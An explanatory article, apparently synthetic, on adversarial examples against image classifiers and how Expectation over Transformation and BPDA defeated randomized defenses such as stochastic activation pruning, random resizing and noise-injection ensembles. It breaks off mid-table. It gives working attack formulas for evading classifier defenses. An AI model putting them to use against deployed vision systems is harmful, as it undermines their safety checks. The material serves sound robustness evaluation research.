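# Randomized defenses against adversarial examples and how Expectation over Transformation defeated them

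## Gradient attacks and how Expectation over Transformation handles randomness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts most people would never notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and around 2018 some of the best known relied on randomness. The classifier made new random choices, in the input or inside the network, every time it ran, so an attacker could not know exactly how it would process an image. A method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT) defeated these defenses, although its inventors had developed it to fool classifiers with objects photographed from many angles.

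### What the attacker may do

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can matter. In a network unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size a, the sum grows by ε · a · n. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so if the average weight has size 0.01, moving each value by one brightness level out of 255 shifts the sum by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum, because its increases and decreases cancel on average.

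Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Without a budget, the exercise would be pointless, because the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. A norm defines the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, computed over all pixels.

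Defenders report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and budget. A weak attack makes this number too high, and readers can't tell from the number alone that the attack was weak.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, they know everything about the model and the defense. For randomized defenses, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this more narrowly: the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the draws themselves. For example, if a defense rotates each image by a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees, the attacker knows the range but not the angle. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, consider a stronger attacker who also knows the random-number generator, which makes the defense deterministic.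 They concede that this setting may be less practical, and the cases in the coming sections all use the weaker attacker.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one label chosen in advance. Athalye and colleagues prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many dog breeds, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

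### One step and many steps

Attackers find these changes with the same machinery that trains the network. Training computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and follows its gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the image so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

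x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, L the loss, and ∇ₓ L the gradient, which holds one slope for every pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. FGSM takes little compute, yet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% with a budget of 0.25.

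But a single step assumes that the loss behaves like a straight slope across the whole budget, and in a deep network it usually bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the slope again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, with the update

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)) )

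where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simple: if a pixel value has strayed more than ε from its original, Π puts it back at the limit. (The name says descent, though the attacker climbs. Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better adversarial examples. They then used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, was 46% accurate against PGD.

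PGD uses the gradient to choose the direction of each step, so if the gradient points in an unhelpful direction, taking more steps won't correct the problem.

### Why randomness looked promising

PGD fits its perturbation closely to one particular function, which makes the perturbation strong but brittle. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) gives an example in which an ordinary attack made Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, label a picture of a tabby cat as a "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label.

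In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reasoned that iterative attacks overfit to the specific network they target, so even low-level operations such as resizing and padding might destroy the structure of the perturbation. If the defense also chooses the operation at random for each image, a white-box attacker cannot know in advance which version of the defense to fit. They considered an attacker who targets every possible version at once, but dismissed this as computationally impossible.

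Randomness hinders the attacker in two ways. During the attack, each gradient comes from one random draw and may be a poor guide to the others. Afterward, the defense makes a new draw, and the perturbation has to work on that one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner classify the first problem as a form of obfuscated gradients, their term for cases where a defense's design denies attackers useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The attacks had to test whether a randomized defense does anything more than obscure gradients in this way.

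### A cat, a turtle and the origin of EOT

EOT grew out of a dispute in July 2017 over how hard it would be to trick self-driving cars. Other researchers had just claimed it would be hard because the cars capture images at many scales and from many angles. Athalye, then at OpenAI, suspected that adversarial examples were fragile only because nobody had tried to make them robust.

The first version of the method appears in Athalye and Sutskever (2017), *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, along with a small experiment that is important for defenses. They wanted to make Inception v3 classify a picture of a tabby cat as an "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1x to 5x, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Plain PGD produced an image that worked only at 1x. They then ran PGD against a fixed set of five classifiers that zoomed by 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x. The resulting image worked at those five levels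 but failed at levels in between. They got an image that worked over the whole range only when they drew new zoom levels at random throughout the attack. An attack can thus overfit to a fixed sample of the randomness, just as it can overfit to a single network.

Athalye then took the idea into the physical world with three other co-authors. The version by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok states the attacker's problem like this:

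maximize over x′: Eₜ[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ]

subject to: Eₜ[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses, and Eₜ is the average over these draws. P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label y′ for the transformed image. In the first line, the attacker therefore looks for an image that the classifier mislabels on average over all the transformed views, whereas an ordinary targeted attack considers only one view.

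The second line is also an average, and for physical objects this makes a difference. An attacker who paints a turtle controls its texture, but what people and cameras see is the turtle from some angle, in some light. The constraint therefore compares t(x′) with t(x), the altered object and the original under the same view, and keeps the expected distance d between them small. To solve the problem, the four researchers turned the constraint into a penalty and maximized

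Eₜ[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · Eₜ[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where λ sets how much visible change costs the attacker. At every step of the optimization they sampled fresh transformations.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" measures success as adversariality, the percentage of random views in which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. For 1,000 flat images, randomly scaled by 0.9 to 1.4, rotated up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted, brightened or darkened, and given added noise, the mean was 96.4%. For 200 computer-rendered 3D examples, shown at any rotation, the mean was 83.4%. The paper also tests a 3D-printed turtle. The distribution for this attack had to cover lighting and the rather poor color accuracy of 3D printers, so it let overall brightness vary between half and double. In 100 photographs taken while walking around the turtle, the classifier labeled it a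 rifle in 82, another incorrect object in 16, and a turtle in 2. The most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster", which are both related to the attacker's target.

EOT generally needs a larger perturbation when the distribution of transformations is wider, and like any attack, it fails if the allowed perturbation is too small. It also fails against some distributions regardless of the perturbation's size. For example, no image stays adversarial if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. However, the defender's classifier could not recognize such an image either. A useful randomized defense has to keep images recognizable, which limits it to distributions where EOT may work.

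Physical attacks still use the method. *Tex3D* (2026), for example, applies it to the surface textures of objects to mislead models that control robots.

### Averaging over the defense's own dice

A randomized defense poses the same mathematical problem as the turtle experiment, except that the random transformations come from the defender instead of the physical world. White-box rules require the defender to publish the distribution of these transformations, so the attacker can set T to that distribution. Athalye and his three co-authors themselves concluded that if robust adversarial examples exist, then randomly transforming the input is not a secure defense.

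What makes the attack practical is a small fact from calculus:

∇ₓ Eₜ[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = Eₜ[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

where f is the classifier. The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. For a defense with finitely many random outcomes this just restates that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and it holds because the odds of each outcome do not depend on the image. The left side looks hopeless to compute when there are thousands of outcomes. But anyone can estimate the right side the way a pollster estimates an average: draw m outcomes, compute m gradients, and take their mean. The attacker never has to visit every version of the defense.

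Putting this estimate into PGD gives the attack that Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write out as

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(xᵢ)), y) ) )

with m new draws t₁, …, tₘ at each step. An attack of k steps needs k × m gradient computations. With 1,000 steps and 30 samples that comes to 30,000 per image, where plain PGD would need 1,000.

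A two-pixel example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a defense runs one of two networks, A or B, with equal chance. At the current image, the loss of A has gradient (3, −1) and the loss of B has gradient (−1, 3). An attacker who draws A takes the signs of its gradient and moves the image by (ε, −ε). To a first approximation, this changes the loss of A by 3ε + ε = 4ε and the loss of B by −ε − 3ε = −4ε. The attacker gains nothing on average, and the image becomes safer for the defender whenever B runs.

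If the attacker averages the two gradients first, the mean is (1, 1) and the signed step is (ε, ε). The loss of A rises by 3ε − ε = 2ε, and so does the loss of B. The gain on A is half what it was, but the attacker now gets the same gain whichever way the coin lands.

| Signed step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to A: (ε, −ε) | +4ε | −4ε | 0 |
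| Along the average: (ε, ε) | +2ε | +2ε | +2ε |

The order matters: the attacker should average the gradients before taking the sign. An attacker who instead draws one network per step and takes the sign each time will move by (ε, −ε) about half the time and by (−ε, ε) the other half, and so will wander around the starting point. Real defenses are often easier to attack than this example, and Gao and colleagues found that long runs of plain PGD often succeed without EOT.

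Taking more samples makes the attacker's gradient estimate more reliable. In the toy case, the estimate has the right signs when A makes up more than a quarter but less than three quarters of the draws. This happens 62.5% of the time with 5 samples, 89% with 10 and 96% with 20, so each doubling helps less than the one before. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a partly similar pattern for a real randomized defense under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Robust accuracy fell with every increase in samples, at every perturbation budget. Going from 10 samples to 20 lowered it by only another 1.06 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, but by 6.34 at 8/255. An evaluation with few samples can therefore overstate robustness, and by more at larger budgets.

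The formula above averages the loss over the draws, but an attacker can instead average the classifier's raw class scores and compute a single loss from the result, as Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) do in *Stochastic Security*. Their defense chooses a label by averaging scores over many random runs, so this attack targets the quantity that determines the label.

### When there is no gradient to average

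EOT assumes that each draw has a usable gradient, but many defenses, randomized or not, contain a step that has none. For example, a preprocessor might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.62 to 0.621 leaves the output at 0.6, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the jumps. An attacker who computes the gradient through this step gets zeros, which don't show how to change the image, even though the rounded image looks much like the original and the network behind it is as vulnerable as before.

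Athalye, Carlini and Wagner dealt with this using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged and uses a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

The simplest case is a preprocessor g whose output stays close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, as with rounding or the removal of noise. The function that returns its input unchanged has slope 1, so the attacker pretends that g has slope 1 as well:

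∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the current image x̂, computes the network's gradient at the preprocessed image, and applies that gradient to x̂ as if the preprocessor were not there. The direction is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps, though BPDA tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

Some preprocessors change the form of the data, so the attacker cannot approximate them with the identity function. One such defense, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. On the backward pass, the attacker instead uses the slope of a smooth function that roughly imitates the preprocessor. For thermometer encoding, this function replaces each sudden jump with a gradual ramp. The defenders' own attack had reduced a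 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. The smooth function should replace the preprocessor only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass as well, the attack became far weaker or stopped working, presumably because it was then optimized against a different defense from the one in use.

BPDA and EOT are easy to combine because BPDA handles non-differentiability and EOT handles randomness. If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker draws m random versions of it, runs each one unchanged on the forward pass, uses the substitute's gradient on the backward pass, and averages the m gradients before taking a step. Attacking two of the input transformations from 2018 required this combination.

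Random restarts do not replace averaging gradients over random draws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined a defense that drops random pixels and fills them in with estimated values. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA and several restarts, which is typically too weak when each step follows the gradient of a single random draw. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients, each with its own random pattern of missing pixels. They also noted that dropping pixels is differentiable, so a stronger attack might use BPDA only for the filling-in and keep the true gradient for the rest.

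That advice still holds, because a poor substitute for the exact gradient can make a defense look much more robust than it is. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a defense that cleans each image in 1,500 small random steps before classifying it. Evaluators had relied on BPDA because storing all the intermediate images for an exact gradient takes too much memory. Du and colleagues recomputed those images when needed instead of keeping them on the graphics card. Both attacks used 20 EOT samples per step and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The defense's robust accuracy was 49.8% with BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

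## Three randomized defenses of 2018 and how each was broken

Thirteen papers on defenses against adversarial examples appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Nine of them argued for white-box robustness from experiments, without a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues examined these nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They reported breaking six of the seven completely and one partially. (An early version of their paper covers only eight defenses, so the figure there is seven of eight.) The other two defenses both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

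Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three types by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because they depend on random draws that the attacker cannot see. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or become extremely large, often because the defense feeds the output of one network run into the next, which amounts to an extremely deep network. They proposed BPDA for shattered gradients and EOT for stochastic ones. For vanishing or exploding gradients, they proposed searching only among images that the defense's loop would leave unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through it.

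| Defense | Type of obfuscated gradient | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% (later corrected) |
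| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |

Defense-GAN is the only defense they broke just partially. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure for detecting adversarial examples and was not originally proposed as a defense.

In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues asked whether their results were right. They had reproduced each defense's original results against the original, weaker attacks, and had shown their own results to the defenders. They pointed out that their code was public and conceded that they could still be wrong, as they were about one of the three randomized defenses.

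### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. Each unit in a layer outputs a number, its activation. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sets some activations to zero every time the network runs, and it mostly spares the large ones. In a layer with activations h₁, h₂, and so on, SAP picks units at random, and the probability of picking unit j is

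pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It makes r such picks and may pick the same unit more than once. Any unit that it never picks becomes zero. A unit that it picks at least once keeps its activation, scaled up to

hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ)

The denominator is the chance that at least one of the r picks lands on unit j. Dividing by it keeps each unit's average output over many runs equal to its original value, which is why Dhillon and colleagues could add SAP to a trained network without retraining it. If a layer has activations 5, 3, 1 and 1 and SAP makes four picks, the unit with activation 5 has a 0.5 probability of being chosen on each pick. It survives 94% of the time, with a new value of 5.3. A unit with activation 1 survives only 34% of the time, but its value then rises to 2.9.

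Their argument for randomness came from game theory. They described attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min over π, max over ρ: E[ L(f_p(x + δ), y) ]

The defender chooses π, a distribution over pruned networks f_p, and the attacker chooses ρ, a distribution over perturbations δ within the budget. In such games the best strategy is generally mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

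But randomizing helps in rock-paper-scissors only because no single move beats all the others. If one perturbation fools 95% of the pruned networks, then SAP's expected accuracy on that image is 5%, however unpredictable each draw is. And the pruned networks are similar by design, since the rescaling makes each one a noisy copy of the same original. The game-theoretic result also shows only that the best strategy is generally random, not that a particular random strategy is good. Dhillon and colleagues tried five other ways of randomizing the network, such as adding noise to its weights or activations, and at most perturbation sizes these did worse than no defense. The game-theoretic argument applies equally to all five, and they left open the question of why SAP should be different.

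In tests from the paper on stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a CIFAR-10 network was 89.8% accurate on clean images without SAP and 83.3% accurate with it. An iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels (about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy to 31.0% without SAP, but only to 76.7% with it.

Athalye and colleagues objected that the defenders had tested SAP only with attacks that take a single gradient step, which is unfair to the March 2018 version of the paper. That version describes how an attacker could average gradients over SAP's randomness, and it reports both single-step attacks with up to 1,000 samples and the iterative attack above, which averaged 10 gradients per step. The critics may have been working from an earlier draft, since their paper first came out in February 2018. They still had a point about the strength of the tests. The iterative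 attack moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and stopped when it had used up the budget, so with a budget of 4 it took only four steps.

The critics' attack also averaged 10 gradients per step. They first had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the backward pass was dividing by numbers very close to zero. The rescaling probably caused this, since its denominator is tiny for weak activations. They then reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image in all ten trials, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%.

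These numbers came from the attackers' re-implementation of SAP, which had a flaw that made the defense weaker than it should have been. Dhillon, the defense's first author, and Carlini, one of its attackers, reported the flaw in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 attack, which used EOT with 10 samples per step, is not effective against a correct implementation. Dhillon and Carlini then broke SAP with a new use of BPDA, running the pruned network on the forward pass and using the undefended network's gradients on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

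Dhillon and colleagues' own results contained a clue to SAP's weakness. They had also tested SAP on adversarial examples made for the undefended network. When each pixel could change by up to 4 brightness levels, these examples reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8%, while the attack that used SAP's own averaged gradients reduced it only to 76.7%. They attributed the gap to random pruning in every layer, which makes SAP's gradients too noisy for 10 samples to average out. The undefended network's gradient has no such noise, and because SAP preserves activations on average, that gradient should point in a useful direction for most random prunings.

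More samples might also have worked, but they took a lot of computing time. A single-step attack with 100 samples took about 0.6 hours for 512 images on eight GPUs. At that rate, a 100-step attack would have taken more than two days.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues left the network alone and randomized its input. Their defense takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, enlarges it to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on a side, and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331 pixels. An image with side s fits in (332 − s)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

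33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

The defense needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the study classified correctly without the random layers, Inception v3 still got 97.3% right with them.

Xie and colleagues' defense also came second among 107 defense teams, with a score of 0.924, in a contest that Google Brain ran at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Independent teams submitted attacks and defenses. Xie and colleagues added their random layers to an adversarially trained network, which alone would have scored 0.773 and come 56th. But the contest did not test defenses against attackers who had studied them individually. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organizers first ran every attack to produce a set of images and then ran every defense on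 all of them. They also wrote that defenses which preprocess the image can be effective against attackers who don't know the model, but had failed against attackers who know about the defense.

Xie and colleagues did consider attackers who know about the random layers. Their strongest test fitted each perturbation to 21 patterns at once: five sizes, with five positions for each of the four smaller sizes and one for the largest. Besides FGSM they used two iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for a small perturbation that changes the label. These are the accuracies of Inception v3 with the random layers:

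| Attack | Fitted to the bare network | Fitted to 1 pattern | Fitted to 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks in the middle column are almost harmless because their perturbations rarely work on a newly drawn pattern, although they cut accuracy to 1.1% on the one pattern they were fitted to. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues found that enlarging an image by a single pixel defeated most of these perturbations. They concluded that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns.

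In the last column, by contrast, going from 1 pattern to 21 lowered accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by about 35 percentage points, even though 21 is a tiny fraction of the 12,528 patterns. That attack left accuracy at 0.6% on the 21 patterns themselves. The perturbation had overfitted to its fixed sample, like the tabby cat fitted to five zoom levels. Xie and colleagues had ruled out attacking all 12,528 patterns, partly because such an attack might not converge.

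EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step. An attack that computed the same 21 gradients per step on new draws would use 2,100 patterns in 100 steps, with no extra computation per step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack Inception v3 with the random layers in place, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They reached 100% targeted success and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten.

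They presented this as a drop from 32.8% to 0.0%, but the 32.8% comes from FGSM, a single-step, untargeted attack, with a budget of 10/255, or about 0.039. EOT lowered accuracy further with a smaller budget and a harder goal, though much of the difference may be due to taking many steps instead of one. The nearest comparison in the defenders' tests is the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack on 21 patterns, which left accuracy at 62.9%, but it measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm and so had a different kind of budget.

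Athalye and colleagues report no attack on the adversarially trained version that came second in the contest. In the defenders' tests with 21 patterns, that version had kept between 86% and 94% accuracy. In their slides, Athalye and colleagues answer "Not usually" to the question of whether they tried the defenses in combination with adversarial training, and add that the combination is sometimes worse than adversarial training alone. EOT probably would have broken the contest entry too. Its network was trained on single-step adversarial examples, and without the random layers, DeepFool cut its accuracy to 0.2% and the Carlini–Wagner attack cut it to 0.9%. Against iterative attacks, the entry depended almost entirely on the random layers, which EOT had defeated on Inception v3.

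### Five input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways of cleaning an image before a network classifies it. Three were simple. Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the network's predictions. Bit-depth reduction stores each color value in 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels. JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, discards fine detail.

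The other two were more elaborate, and Guo and colleagues considered them the strongest. Total variance minimization drops each pixel with probability 0.5 and then rebuilds the image by solving

minimize over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is a random mask with a 1 for every pixel the defense keeps and a 0 for every pixel it drops, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and TV(z) measures how much neighboring pixels in the new image z differ. The first term keeps z close to the pixels that were kept, and the second favors a smooth image. An adversarial perturbation is usually small and speckled, so the smoothing removes much of it.

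Image quilting rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For each patch, the defense finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million from clean photographs and picks one at random. The finished image contains no pixels that the attacker changed, but the attacker still has some influence because the changed pixels determine which patches count as similar.

Guo and colleagues reported that their best defenses stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. In their gray-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights but doesn't know that the defense transforms the image, so neither figure comes from a white-box test. But they argued that a complex, non-differentiable and random transformation would be difficult to attack even for someone who knew about it, and they called randomness "particularly crucial" for strong defenses.

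Their experiments give only weak support to the claim about randomness. Quilting did best in the black-box tests, where it stopped 80–90% of attacks, but in those tests it always took the single most similar patch, so the result didn't depend on randomness. In the later gray-box tests, it picked at random among ten patches and kept 30.5% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 48.4% for total variance minimization and 41.1% for cropping. The attacks in the two settings differ, so the drop doesn't show that randomness hurt quilting.

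Athalye and colleagues chose their attack according to whether each defense was random, non-differentiable, or both. Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, and EOT alone defeated it. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic but non-differentiable, so they used BPDA. Total variance minimization and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they combined EOT with BPDA. They first reproduced the defenders' results on an Inception v3 classifier, where the strongest defenses had over 60% accuracy. Their attack on this classifier then reached 100% targeted success and reduced the strongest defense to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

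Their paper contradicts itself about the size of that budget. The summary table lists an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.005, while the text says 0.05. Both use the root-mean-square change, which is the typical change per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale. The text also gives the budget in the defenders' own measure, as a normalized perturbation of 0.01, and this settles the matter. The normalized measure divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the image, so

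root-mean-square change = 0.01 × root-mean-square pixel value

Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the change can be at most 0.01. That rules out 0.05, while 0.005 matches a typical pixel value of 0.5. The correct budget is therefore almost certainly 0.005, a little over one brightness level out of 255, and the attack was stronger than the text suggests.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately, but Guo and colleagues had also combined them. Their combination of cropping, total variance minimization and quilting kept 51.5% accuracy against a gray-box DeepFool attack. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their slides, and replied that several weak defenses usually don't make a strong one unless there is reason to think they cover each other's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues had given no such reason, and in their black-box tests, combining defenses gained only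 1–2 percentage points.

According to a footnote in the attack paper, the defenders told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. That may be true, but the paper reports no test of it. The protection would then depend on keeping the method secret, and the defenders took their patches at random from ImageNet's training photographs, which an attacker could also sample.

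## Noise-injection ensembles and the Barrage of Random Transforms

Stochastic activation pruning and random resizing add randomness to an already trained network. Other defenders trained the network with the noise in place so that it could learn to classify well despite it.

### Random Self-Ensemble

A group of different networks is usually harder to fool than a single one, but storing many networks is expensive. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, made one network behave like many. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) puts a noise layer before every convolution layer, the type of layer that scans an image for local patterns. The noise layer adds a new random number z to each value v that passes through it:

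v → v + z, with z drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, σ was 0.2 for the noise on the image and 0.1 for the noise deeper in the network. To classify an image, RSE runs the network n times, adds up the class probabilities from the runs, and picks the class with the highest total. Liu and colleagues used 50 runs, though accuracy leveled off at about 10.

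The network has to see the noise during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy fell to about 20% on clean images. They therefore minimized the average loss over noise draws, and a standard inequality shows why this also trains the ensemble:

−log E[p_y] ≤ E[−log p_y]

where p_y is the probability that one noisy run gives to the true label. The loss of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average loss of the single runs, so pushing down the right side also limits the left.

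Liu and colleagues also argued that the noise makes the network itself more robust. For small σ, the average loss is roughly the noise-free loss plus σ²/2 times a measure of the loss's curvature, so training with noise favors a loss with less curvature. They equated this with a limit on how fast the loss can change as the input changes, which would be real robustness. That step is weak because it assumes the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true of deep networks, and because a loss can have little curvature and still be steep.

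Their comparison with other defenses rests on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′)

where g is lower the closer the classifier is to a mistake. A larger c makes the attacker accept a bigger change to the image. At c = 0.03, an unprotected network fell to 8.9% accuracy and the best rival defense to 47.9%, while RSE kept 86.1%. At c = 0.2, RSE was down to 34.8%. Liu and colleagues did adapt g to the random layers, following an earlier attack on ensembles, so they did not ignore the randomness. But this attack has no fixed perturbation budget, and its results say little about robust accuracy at, for example, 8/255.

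In one of their side results, averaging 50 runs beat a single run by about 8 percentage points under weaker attacks but did worse than a single run once c exceeded 1. They suspected that a strong attack fools most of the noisy versions, so the vote is wrong too, which is the outcome EOT aims for.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, later tested RSE-style noise layers with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded on 100% of images. EOT with 10 samples improved the attacks only marginally. Switching the noise off while computing gradients worked about as well as EOT with a tenth of the computation, so the noise-free network could stand in for the random versions when computing gradients, as it could with stochastic activation pruning.

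However, Wang and colleagues tested a much weaker form of RSE. The recommended noise cut clean accuracy to 60% on their small network, so they used noise ten times smaller. Noise mild enough to leave that network's accuracy intact gave no protection at 8/255, but this doesn't show how the original, noisier RSE would do against EOT.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Choosing the noise level by hand for every layer is awkward, so Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose it. Their defense, PNI, usually adds noise to the network's weights:

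ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²)

where vᵢ is one weight, σ is the standard deviation of all the weights in its layer, and α is a number that the network learns for each layer. If α is 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights.

In ordinary training, α shrank from its starting value of 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer, because noise only makes it harder to fit the training images. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, so that the noise could help against attacks during training. The first five layers then kept an α between about 0.05 and 0.77, while the others stayed below 0.04. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), who proposed a rival noise-injection method in *Learn2Perturb*, argue that adversarial training only partly offsets this shrinkage.

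Because PNI always comes with adversarial training, its headline accuracy mixes two effects. Rakin and colleagues report enough variants of a small CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-20, to separate them. The attack is PGD with seven steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Noise at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with PNI | On | 92.1% | 0.0% |
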